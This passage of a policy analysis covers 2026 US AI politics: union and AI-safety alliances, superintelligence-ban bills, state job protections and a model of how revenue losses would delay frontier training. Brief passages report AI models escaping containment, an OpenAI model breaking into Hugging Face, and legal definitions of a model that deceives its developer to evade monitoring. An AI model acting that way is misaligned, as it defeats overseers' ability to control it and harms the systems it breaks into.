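- The Democratic leaders of the House called it an attack on environmental law and on the sovereignty of Native American tribes. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, a Democrat, voted against it over its treatment of the tribes.
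- The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called it a "backdoor bailout". In AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), it argued that the bill overrides the few powers that states, towns and tribes have over data centres, days after voters had used them.
- Hawley and Mike Rounds of South Dakota were the only Republican senators to vote no.

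Few of the published objections concerned jobs that AI might replace, and none of the main opponents made that the centre of their case.

The votes on the permitting reform bill show how much influence populist positions on AI have in Congress. CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026) reports that 46 House Democrats voted for the bill and 165 against, with 11 Republicans also opposed. In the Senate, 15 Democrats voted for it, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. According to the campaign site No Dirty Data Center Deal, Blumenthal, Hawley's partner on two AI bills, was among the senators who voted to move it forward on 16 November, but Sanders was not. For many Democrats, cheaper power and easier permits for wind and solar farms mattered more than slowing data centres.

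Heinrich, who has done most to make data centres pay, rejects a moratorium. He argued in E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* that a ban would push data centres to places with the lowest standards and the least power to object. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he would consider a moratorium if Congress could not agree on federal safeguards. His view will matter more in January, when Democrats take control of the House, although Trump can veto anything they pass until 2029.

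The new charges will do little to slow frontier training in the meantime. If Heinrich's estimate is right, data centres will pay about $3.5 billion a year more than before, which is less than 1% of the $1 trillion or more that Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest in AI in 2026.

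## Alliances between unions and AI safety groups

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is the best evidence that concern about jobs can turn into support for a limit on frontier AI. Two large unions signed it alongside AI safety groups, Steve Bannon and several religious organisations, and one clause calls for prohibiting superintelligence. There is little sign that the unions have promoted that clause since.

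### How the declaration came about

About 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel in late January to agree on the text. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had invited them without saying who else was coming, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026). Church leaders, conservative academics and trade unionists attended. Earlier workshops had produced the draft, which Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, helped write, but she could not attend the final meeting.

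The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar had produced 23 principles that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that companies' views tended to dominate such gatherings because of the companies' size and money. In New Orleans, 94 per cent of those present approved even the least popular principle, but the institute had chosen the guests.

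The final text of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles. Its superintelligence clause closely follows the October 2025 statement and sets the same two conditions, scientific consensus and public support. Another principle rules out designing systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. A third requires independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control. Unlike job protections, these principles would bind companies before a model is in use.

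The signers ask for much less for workers. They want the gains from AI shared broadly and democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work, but they do not ask for bargaining rights, retraining or limits on layoffs. A union that signed was therefore mostly endorsing other signers' demands.

Tegmark connected the two causes by saying that companies want to build superintelligence, "which, by definition, can replace every human job", as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported. By this argument, a ban on superintelligence is the broadest job protection possible. The argument is right but incomplete, because employers can replace many people with much weaker systems. If AI caused the shortfall of young workers in the Stanford payroll data, the models responsible already exist, and a ban on superintelligence would not bring those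 jobs back.

### What a signature commits a union to

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute among the signers. The Verge at first reported that the AFL-CIO itself had signed, but later printed a correction because the Tech Institute is a separate organisation.

The religious signers include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. The AI safety groups PauseAI, ControlAI and Encode also signed. Individual signers include Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who helped estimate how many American jobs Chinese imports eliminated.

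The signatories said only that they "agree with the spirit of" the principles, and none promised to lobby, spend money or withhold support from a candidate. One signer, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work, but none of the labour organisations added a reservation. They may have accepted every principle, or thought that a statement without obligations was not worth qualifying.

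The AFL-CIO's convention that June was a harder test because delegates were deciding what the federation would campaign for. Resolution 7 does not call for a limit on frontier AI, although the AFT and SAG-AFTRA both belong to the federation. The unions that signed in March had no construction members who might lose work under a ban.

The AI safety side funded the declaration. The institute announced plans to spend up to $8 million on advertising in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). As a charity, it cannot campaign for candidates. Press coverage of the coalition mentions no union spending or lobbying on the superintelligence clause, though federal lobbying records might show some.

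There is also little sign that voters reward candidates for supporting the cause. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman whom the industry's main political fund had singled out, lost his congressional primary in June after a campaign centred on AI safety. Many things decide a primary, so the result is weak evidence, but it won't have encouraged other candidates.

Weingarten's statements on AI safety go further than those of most union leaders. According to VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*, she said that warnings of AI agents extinguishing humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction". In September she told Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, that politicians should make safety as important as innovation. But her example of a solution was an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out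 of AI training and gives teachers more information about the tools. The agreement does not limit the size of the models Microsoft can train.

### The letter to Congress

In the spring of 2026, unions and safety groups also signed a joint letter to Congress about workers. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, led the effort with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups, and reproduces the letter in *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

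This time the AFL-CIO itself signed, along with the AFT, the public employees' union AFSCME, the Communications Workers of America, the Service Employees International Union, the United Food and Commercial Workers and the Writers Guild of America West. The AI safety groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter went to Congress.

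The signers ask for a federal law centred on workers' rights and livelihoods. They praise existing bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better labour-market data. They also want any federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states can pass stricter rules. The letter does not mention frontier training, superintelligence or loss of control.

The demand about state laws still helps safety campaigners, who would also lose from preemption. Their shared interest in blocking a bill is a firmer basis for cooperation than the declaration, because neither side has to give anything up.

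### Who backed the ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put the superintelligence clause into a bill, which they unveiled on 23 September. No union had a visible part in the launch, and Sanders's office had named no endorsers when it announced the bill on 3 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that employees of AI companies and outside experts had signed on in support. By contrast, the nurses' union and the university professors' association had both endorsed Sanders's data-centre moratorium that spring.

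Some safety advocates also declined to endorse the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI and signed the declaration, credited the sponsors with pushing Congress to act but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Signing the declaration did not commit him to supporting the bill, because the declaration's prohibition would end once scientists and the public were satisfied, while the bill's ban is permanent and carries prison sentences.

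| Text | Labour support | Safety support | Frontier limit? | Job protections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March | AFT, SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, ControlAI, Encode and others | Yes | Only a general call for democratic support |
| Letter to Congress, spring | AFL-CIO and several large unions | Future of Life Institute, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation | No | Yes, in general terms |
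| AFL-CIO Resolution 7, June | AFL-CIO | Not a joint text | No | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September | None named at the announcement | AI company employees and experts; Alliance for Secure AI declined | Yes | No |

So far, safety groups have supported unions more than unions have supported them. The Future of Life Institute has endorsed the unions' demands, but the AFL-CIO has not endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence.

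### The charge that talk of extinction is hype

Some on the left distrust the safety campaigners' whole subject. Walker summarised their complaint as the view that "doomerism" is another form of hype for the AI industry, and that society should concentrate on the technology's human-scale effects. After the summer's escapes, one writer in Common Dreams said that "a rogue agent doubles as a press release." The reasoning is that when a company says its product is dangerous enough to end the world, it also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which is what investors want to hear.

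The suspicion has some history behind it. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, then founded his own AI company. He had also given the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, as the World Socialist Web Site, a far-left critic of the institute, points out in *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026).

But companies would gain little from marketing that leads senators to propose 20-year prison terms. Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the ban, said that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, though he stressed that this was a personal view. Dawn reported that prominent figures in Silicon Valley and the White House attack the Future of Life Institute for slowing innovation, which would be odd if its warnings were good for business. Another article in Common Dreams answered the sceptics from the left, arguing that nobody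 can dismiss superintelligence as science fiction "while the industry treats superintelligence as a business plan". Even if executives profit from a warning, it could still be true.

The more awkward problem for an alliance is that people also doubt the industry's claims about job losses. According to Mills Rodrigo, Altman predicted in 2019 that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but softened that forecast in May 2026. Some employers use AI as an excuse for job cuts. A trade unionist who thinks AI is mainly an excuse has good reason to want rules on layoffs and surveillance, but no reason to want a limit on training, because on this view the models will never be very powerful.

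### What safety advocates fear from job campaigns

Safety advocates have their own doubts about the partnership. Anton Leicht warns that recruits who join over jobs will end up choosing the movement's demands. The letter to Congress fits this worry, since three organisations that work on AI safety signed it even though it does not mention safety from frontier models. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which more than 50 organisations launched in September, may be moving in another direction. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) describes members from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building. One of the five workstreams on the coalition's website is designing AI systems that are safe, open and fair, but none of the five descriptions mentions a prohibition on superintelligence.

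Defenders of the alliance can answer that the signers gave up nothing by supporting workers. When John Sherman spoke of having to "take side roads", he assumed that campaigners would remember their original goal. The Future of Life Institute, at least, kept its own demand and raised it again in Washington in September.

The other doubt is whether the alliance can appeal to both parties. Few Republicans would have signed the letter, which accuses the Trump administration of doing the bidding of "tech oligarchs" and addresses one of its requests to a commission of House Democrats. Weingarten told Curi that she hoped Democratic politicians would take up safety and that it would help "turn the tide" in the election. In October, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that Guardrails Action had threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" unless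 they committed to safety regulation.

Republican support for a limit on frontier AI could fall if voters came to see it as part of a union programme. Republicans and Democrats were much closer on controlling superhuman AI in the AI Policy Institute's poll than they were on helping displaced workers in Blue Rose Research's poll.

The institute has tried to prevent this by maintaining ties with conservatives. In March, Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots. Sanders and Bannon appeared one after the other at its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. The programme also included AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler, Weingarten and two conservative Republicans, Senator Marsha Blackburn and Representative Chip Roy.

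That breadth has drawn criticism from the left. The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication hostile to both Sanders and the union leadership, accused them of legitimising fascists. It objected particularly to Amy Kremer, who leads Humans First and whose earlier group organised the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Many union members might also dislike seeing their president on a platform with Bannon. According to Nguyen, Weingarten replies that the AFT alone can put only so much pressure on lawmakers, who would be much more nervous if several unions, religious groups and some of their political opponents asked for the same thing.

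### The bargain

Political scientists call this kind of exchange logrolling. Each side supports a demand that matters less to it in return for help with its own main demand. Safety groups can offer unions technical experts, contacts among conservatives and money for advertising. Unions can offer members in every state and lobbyists whom legislators already know. The trade works as long as neither side gives up much by supporting the other's demand, as when a safety group backs bargaining rights and a teachers' union backs a ban on superintelligence.

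An alliance between unions and AI safety groups could break first over construction jobs. Once a limit on frontier AI development threatens those jobs, the AFL-CIO has to choose between its promise to the safety groups and the interests of its own building unions.

A government or company could also satisfy one partner and leave the other with nothing. Congress might offer federal safety tests for frontier models in exchange for cancelling state AI laws. Some safety groups would be tempted to accept, but the unions would lose the state workplace rules they had won. Or an AI company could pay for retraining and sign an agreement like Microsoft's with the teachers, which would give union members less reason to fight over training runs. The Future of Life Institute would now find the first deal embarrassing to accept, because it signed the letter to Congress.

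The partners already disagree about China. At the Assembly, Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from all American chips and technology, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). A treaty would require the two governments to cooperate, but Trump told the United Nations the following week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Bannon's supporters might accept a limit on American companies if China were too far behind to benefit. Sanders's bill leaves some room for both approaches, since it would make it US policy to pursue both international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence.

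## Why job protections may leave frontier training untouched

While unions and safety groups were signing declarations in 2026, states were passing laws about AI at work. Nearly all of these laws put duties on whoever uses AI, such as an employer, a clinic or a taxi company. This is a sensible way to protect workers, because employers decide whether to replace them and a state can inspect employers within its borders. But frontier training happens inside a few companies that the laws hardly mention. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that measures the computing power behind AI, covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm. A state could protect all its drivers, nurses and clerks without changing what those five companies train.

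### Whom the laws bind

Connecticut shows the pattern most clearly because one act covers layoffs, hiring software, chatbots and frontier developers. Governor Ned Lamont signed it in May 2026. Since October, employers who file notice of a mass layoff must tell the state whether the layoff is "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change", according to *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026), a briefing for employers by the law firm Proskauer. The question also covers other technological changes, so an employer may answer "yes" even if AI was not the cause.

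The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) also covers software that helps decide whom to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss. From October 2027, employers must warn people in writing before such software influences a decision about them. The notice must give the product's trade name and the kinds of personal data it uses. The developer must give employers the information they need for these notices, but only if it marketed or sold the product for employment decisions. A company that sells a general-purpose model would normally have no such duty, even if one of its thousands of customers built a hiring tool on it.

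These notice rules apply only to decisions that an employer makes about an individual from that person's data, so they do not cover replacing workers with AI and would not reveal hires that were never made.

California's legislature went further in 2025 and passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. The bill would have kept a manager involved in each dismissal, but the manager could still have dismissed people because a machine was cheaper.

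The Massachusetts safety-operator bill that the Teamsters support would protect jobs more directly. It would apply to companies that run autonomous vehicles. One of them, Waymo, shares a parent company with Google DeepMind, so the bill could cost the owner of a frontier developer some money.

Licensing rules protect therapists in a similar way. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, though therapists may use AI for their paperwork. Connecticut's act will restrict "companion" chatbots from January 2027. Their operators must detect signs of suicidal intent and refer users to help. They also must not let a chatbot offer mental health services to a minor unless it meets clinical standards. The act exempts a company that supplies a model to another business and does not control how the product reaches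 users. A developer that runs its own chatbot may have to comply, but it could do so by adding filters to a finished model or training it a little more.

| Measure | Status | Who must comply | What a frontier developer would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut layoff notices | In force since October 2026 | Employers planning mass layoffs | Nothing, unless it dismisses its own staff there |
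| Connecticut notices about hiring software | Apply from October 2027 | Employers and sellers of such software | Supply information, if it sells a hiring tool |
| California limits on automated dismissal | Vetoed in October 2025 | Employers | Nothing in its models |
| Massachusetts safety operators | Proposed | Companies running autonomous vehicles | Nothing in its models |
| Illinois therapy law | In force since August 2025 | Anyone offering therapy to the public | Stop offering its chatbot as a therapist |
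| Connecticut companion chatbots | Apply from January 2027 | Companies running the chatbots | Add crisis referrals, reminders and protections for minors |

One section of the Connecticut act does single out developers of large models. It protects employees who report a catastrophic risk at any company that uses, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The largest developers must also set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 2027. These rules could help safety campaigners learn about a dangerous model early, but they do not limit training, and the maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation.

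### A bill for frontier developers

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has the opposite gap. Its main requirements will not apply to most companies that use AI in their daily operations, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), another law firm's briefing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the discussion draft on 4 June 2026.

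Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a policy group's comparison of the draft with state laws, developers with revenue above $50 million would publish a report on each new model no later than its release. They would also report serious safety incidents to a federal centre within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have two further duties:

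- They would write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The plan would have to cover models that a company uses only internally.
- They would hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that, and give the auditor access to unredacted documents.

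This requires far more of these companies than any job protection does, but it still doesn't set a limit on frontier training. A developer would choose its own risk thresholds. An auditor would judge whether its plan was adequate, but nobody would have to approve a training run. The fines would reach $1 million a day, while OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI, or roughly $137 million a day. Attorneys general could also seek an injunction, which would probably worry a developer more.

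The draft's provisions on jobs would mostly collect information, and none would stop an employer from replacing workers with AI, though Trahan said that the draft "protects workers". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer would have to describe the AI, estimate what share of the losses it caused and report any retraining. The Labor Department would publish forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI. It would also have a year to study a programme to help displaced workers, modelled on the one for people who lose jobs to imports. AI developers could voluntarily share data on how companies use their products.

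The layoff notices could still affect who gets blamed. New York asks only whether AI or automation played a part in a layoff, while the federal version would give the press the percentage attributed to AI. But the federal notice would have to name the type of AI and not the company that made it, so the employer would remain the obvious target.

### Separate negotiations

Congress has already begun to separate the draft's frontier rules from its jobs provisions. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports. Its Republican co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, said that it focused "only on the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin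 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Like Sanders's ban on superintelligence, the next demand to strengthen the bill came from a security failure. After the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. State frontier laws count it as a safety incident when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft's definition left this out. Progress was slow in any case, and in mid-September Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

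The draft's preemption clause would separate the two subjects further. For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use them. The federal rules would override the frontier safety laws of California and New York, as well as a similar bill that the Illinois legislature had passed. The clause would also block a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The therapy law and the safety-operator bill would probably survive because they concern use.

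If that clause became law and job losses then caused a backlash, state legislators could pass as many job protections as they liked but could not limit frontier training. Campaigners would have to win that limit in Congress, where the industry has the most lobbyists, and the president could veto it.

The clause could also weaken the alliance between unions and safety groups, whose firmest common interest is stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group advertised against it in Trahan's state. Unions would have less to lose from this clause than from the broad ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025. They would still have some reason to object because, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, many state laws do not separate development from use. For example,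 a rule that a hiring tool must pass a bias test before it is sold could count as regulating either one.

Some safety specialists would accept a version of the bargain. The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the draft as written but argued that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Congress could pass such a bill without adding any new job protections.

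### How much lost revenue would delay training

Job protections could still slow frontier training by costing developers money. SpaceX has warned its investors that restrictions on AI might cost it money. How long any delay lasts depends mostly on how fast the computing power used for training is growing.

Suppose that this computing power grows by a factor of *g* every year, and that lost revenue cuts it once by a share *x*. The developer is left with (1 − *x*) of what it would have had, and then continues to grow at the same rate. It makes up the lost ground after *d* years, when growth has cancelled the cut:

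(1 − *x*) × *g*ᵈ = 1

Taking natural logarithms, written ln, gives the delay:

*d* = ln(1/(1 − *x*)) / ln(*g*)

If computing power grows fourfold a year, a 20 per cent cut sets it back by about two months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the newest estimate of growth, which is that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI has put the 90 per cent range at fourfold to sixfold. The 20 per cent figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured how much revenue a job protection would cost a developer.

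| Assumed cut in training compute | Delay if growth is 4× a year | 5× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 months | 0.8 months | 0.7 months |
| 20% | 1.9 months | 1.7 months | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 5.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 80% | 13.9 months | 12.0 months | 10.8 months |

Losing half the budget would delay frontier training by only about five months, because training compute now doubles in about that time. A law that cut the budget by four-fifths would delay it by about a year.

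A 20 per cent cut is also a high estimate of the loss that job protections would cause AI developers. Layoff notices cost developers almost nothing, since an employer can file one and keep paying for the model. None of the laws in the first table would stop a software company from writing its code with AI. The calculation also assumes that a developer would take the whole loss out of its training budget, but it could cut other spending first. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. Cutting experiments would protect the next big run, although it would slow the research behind later ones.

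The formula measures delay only in computing power, but models also become more capable as developers find ways to get more out of each chip. If better methods also tripled what developers get from the same computing power each year (again an assumption), a 20 per cent cut would cause a delay of about one month.

A lasting fall in the growth of computing power would matter much more than a single cut, because the delay increases every year. If growth dropped from fivefold to fourfold a year, the computing power due in two years would arrive about four months late. A drop to threefold would make it eleven months late.

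### If investors lose confidence

Investors might react much more strongly than a 20 per cent loss of revenue suggests. They are paying for profits they expect years from now, many of which depend on AI doing work that people do today. One strict job protection in a large state would remove few sales, but it could persuade investors that other states would follow. Spending would then fall before most of those laws existed.

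Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much slower spending growth could delay frontier training. The cost of frontier training has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and cheaper, better chips account for most of the remaining growth in computing power. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year instead and chips kept improving at the same pace, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and the level due in two years would arrive about six months late. If investors refused to let spending grow at all, it would arrive six or seven years late.

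That last case shows why a loss of confidence could slow frontier training when job protections alone cannot. Little so far suggests that such a loss is likely. Connecticut passed its act in the same year that companies were on course to invest more than $1 trillion in AI. A loss of confidence would also take time to affect training runs. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the computing power due in 2028 will come from sites already under construction.

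Growth in training compute may slow for reasons unrelated to politics. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the world's supply of AI chips because they started with a small share of it. As their share increases, their growth will depend more on how many chips the industry can make. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at only that rate, a 20 per cent cut would delay training by about three months instead of less than two. Job protections would therefore delay training somewhat more if growth had already slowed.

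### Whether one rule leads to another

A supporter of the jobs route can accept these figures and still argue that a first law makes the next one easier, because legislators learn the subject, officials gain experience enforcing rules, and companies that said regulation was impossible have to comply with it.

Connecticut offers a little support for this. Its act, which covers chatbots, hiring software and layoffs, also sets up a working group to recommend further AI laws, including legislation on general-purpose models and on the kind of independent auditors that the federal draft would use. But legislators asked the group for proposals on the *use* of general-purpose models, and their definition excludes models still in research before their release. They also reserved several of the group's seats for industry representatives.

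The evidence that frontier rules lead to other frontier rules is better than the evidence that job protections do. The federal draft closely follows the laws in California and New York and the Illinois bill, down to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Those states gave Congress definitions and duties that it could copy. Laws on layoff notices or therapy licences contain nothing that a legislator could adapt into a limit on training, so they could help only by getting legislators used to regulating AI. No American frontier law yet appears to have grown out of a job protection.

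### Keeping the best models in-house

Some safety campaigners fear that job protections could make matters worse if developers responded by keeping their models in-house for their own research, as Leicht forecast.

The fear that lower customer use would speed up research is reasonable in the short run. Developers use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to do research, and OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between the two in 2025. If customers used a fifth less computing power and OpenAI moved the idle chips to research, research computing would rise by about a fifth, which by the formula above would bring progress forward by about six weeks. OpenAI could do this only while it could keep paying for chips that no longer earned revenue.

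Over a longer period, customers help pay for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power rose from the equivalent of about 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later. The share used for research fell because more chips were answering users, but even half of the later total is more than twice everything the company had a year earlier. Sales and research grew together, and a developer that lost many of its customers would struggle to buy the next generation of chips unless investors covered the difference.

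Existing job protections are also too narrow to free much computing power for research. Requiring a human in a driverless taxi, for example, frees almost none. A ban on replacing office workers might free a good deal, but a legislature considering one could deal with the danger by regulating developers' internal use of their models at the same time. The Great American AI Act would make a start by requiring developers' risk plans to address models used inside the company, including the risk that one evades human oversight.

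Job protections could also apply to AI developers, because they are employers too. California's vetoed bill would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco. A stronger law that prevented employers from replacing staff with AI would limit how far those companies could automate their own researchers' jobs. But it would protect only people who already had jobs there, so a developer could comply by keeping all its researchers and still add thousands of AI agents to work beside them.

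## Whether income support and public ownership would calm the backlash

Governments might calm voters' anger about AI by paying people who lose work to it, and the pressure to limit frontier AI might then stall.

The idea of compensating workers to prevent a backlash is older than AI. After the Second World War, governments opened their markets to imports while expanding the welfare state, which political scientists call embedded liberalism. *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration* (Balcazar and Lee, 2025) describes the reasoning that workers will oppose freer trade unless they receive, or expect to receive, compensation in proportion to what they lose.

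The American version was Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which President Kennedy proposed in 1962. Three or more laid-off workers, or their union, could petition the Labor Department. If an investigator agreed that they had lost their jobs because of trade, they could get retraining, income support and help with health costs. Several plans to help workers displaced by AI are modelled on it, but the programme has taken no new petitions since Congress let it lapse in July 2022.

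### What trade assistance did to votes

The political scientist Yotam Margalit collected all 22,287 petitions for this assistance from 1996 to 2004, which covered about 2.1 million workers. Margalit matched them to layoffs and presidential votes in 3,111 counties, according to *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), a summary from the journal's publisher. In 2004 George W. Bush lost about one vote for every seven jobs lost to foreign competition. The national loss was only 0.2 percentage points, and the wider benefits of trade probably won those votes back, but the loss was 4 points or more in the hardest-hit counties, as Good Authority, a political science site, reported.

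Voters punished presidents much less for jobs lost to other causes than for jobs lost to foreign competition. Margalit's explanation is that a foreign country is easy to blame. *Costly jobs* (2011) also found that the penalty was smaller where the government had approved more of the harmed workers for training and income support. So this support softened the reaction but didn't remove it.

Ritchie and You found in *Trump and trade* (2021) that trade assistance was associated with lower support for Donald Trump, who was campaigning against globalisation, in both the primary and the general election of 2016. Like Margalit's result, this is only a correlation. A town whose workers file successful claims may also have a stronger union or better local officials, and either could affect how people vote.

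Balcazar and Lee got round that problem by comparing counties whose petitions had gone to faster or slower investigators. Some investigators were much slower than others, and the Labor Department gave each petition to a single investigator, mostly according to workload, so whether a town got a fast or slow one was close to luck. Balcazar and Lee used 56,777 petitions to measure how slow each of 192 investigators tended to be. By law a decision should have taken 40 days, but in 2009 the average was 153.

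In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, about 100 extra days of delay in deciding workers' claims raised the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote by 2.8 points compared with 2008, and by 3 points compared with 2012. Whether the workers eventually won their claim made little difference. In surveys, union members thought worse of the president where investigators were slow, while other people's opinions hardly changed. Balcazar and Lee think this is because union members tell one another how their claims are going. An AI fund that paid late could therefore do the most political damage among the best-organised workers.

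Two other studies bear on whether payments would replace the demand for restrictions. Pelc and Kim (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment vs. Trade Protection*, found that counties whose workers had already won assistance asked for less protection against imports. An AI company would hope for a similar result, since import protection is the trade equivalent of job protections. But Kim and Gulotty (2024), in *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, found that between 1990 and 2007 assistance lost incumbents votes in places that trade had harmed only slightly. They attribute this to the payments making people aware of a harm they had barely noticed.

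So far AI's effect on jobs looks more like a slight harm than a severe one, because it consists mostly of the loss of scattered hires that employers would otherwise have made. A national benefit for workers displaced by AI might do more than any campaign has to make voters connect AI with lost work.

The size of a payment may matter less than people assume. When Trump's 2018 trade war hurt farmers, the government compensated them with a formula that overpaid some and underpaid others, depending only on their crops. *Policy Impact and Voter Mobilization* followed more than 165,000 affected voters and found that a better payment made almost no difference to how many Republican farmers voted in the midterms.

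### Taxing AI to pay workers

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a Democrat who may run for president in 2028, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes the bill's three new taxes, on digital advertising, on the use of AI (measured by the data that models generate) and on AI companies' "excess profits". The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. The fund would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 per cent of a worker's previous wage for 26 weeks, support small businesses, and pay for service jobs that lead to careers that depend on human judgment or physical presence.

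The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it, but it has support outside Congress. Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes the presidents of the Teamsters and the AFT, Gina Raimondo of RAISE US, and Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft. Raimondo argued that the country can't leave workers behind "if we want to win the global AI competition". On that view, compensating workers is a way to keep AI development going. Randi Weingarten of the AFT praised the bill for combining innovation with safety, although its main provisions don't limit the training of AI models.

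A House bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, which companies count to charge customers. The revenue would go to housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to ModernAction (2026), a site that tracks legislation. Garekar reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres.

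Some executives say they would accept taxes on AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3 per cent tax on the revenue companies earn from use of their models, with the proceeds "redistributed in some way", according to Fortune (2026). Amodei called it a reasonable solution, though not in his own economic interest. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, would accept a 10 per cent tax on tokens. Both taxes would cost much less than a frontier limit. If a developer took a 3 per cent loss entirely out of its training budget, and computing power for training kept growing fivefold a year, its next model would arrive about a week late.

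### What it would cost to replace half the pay

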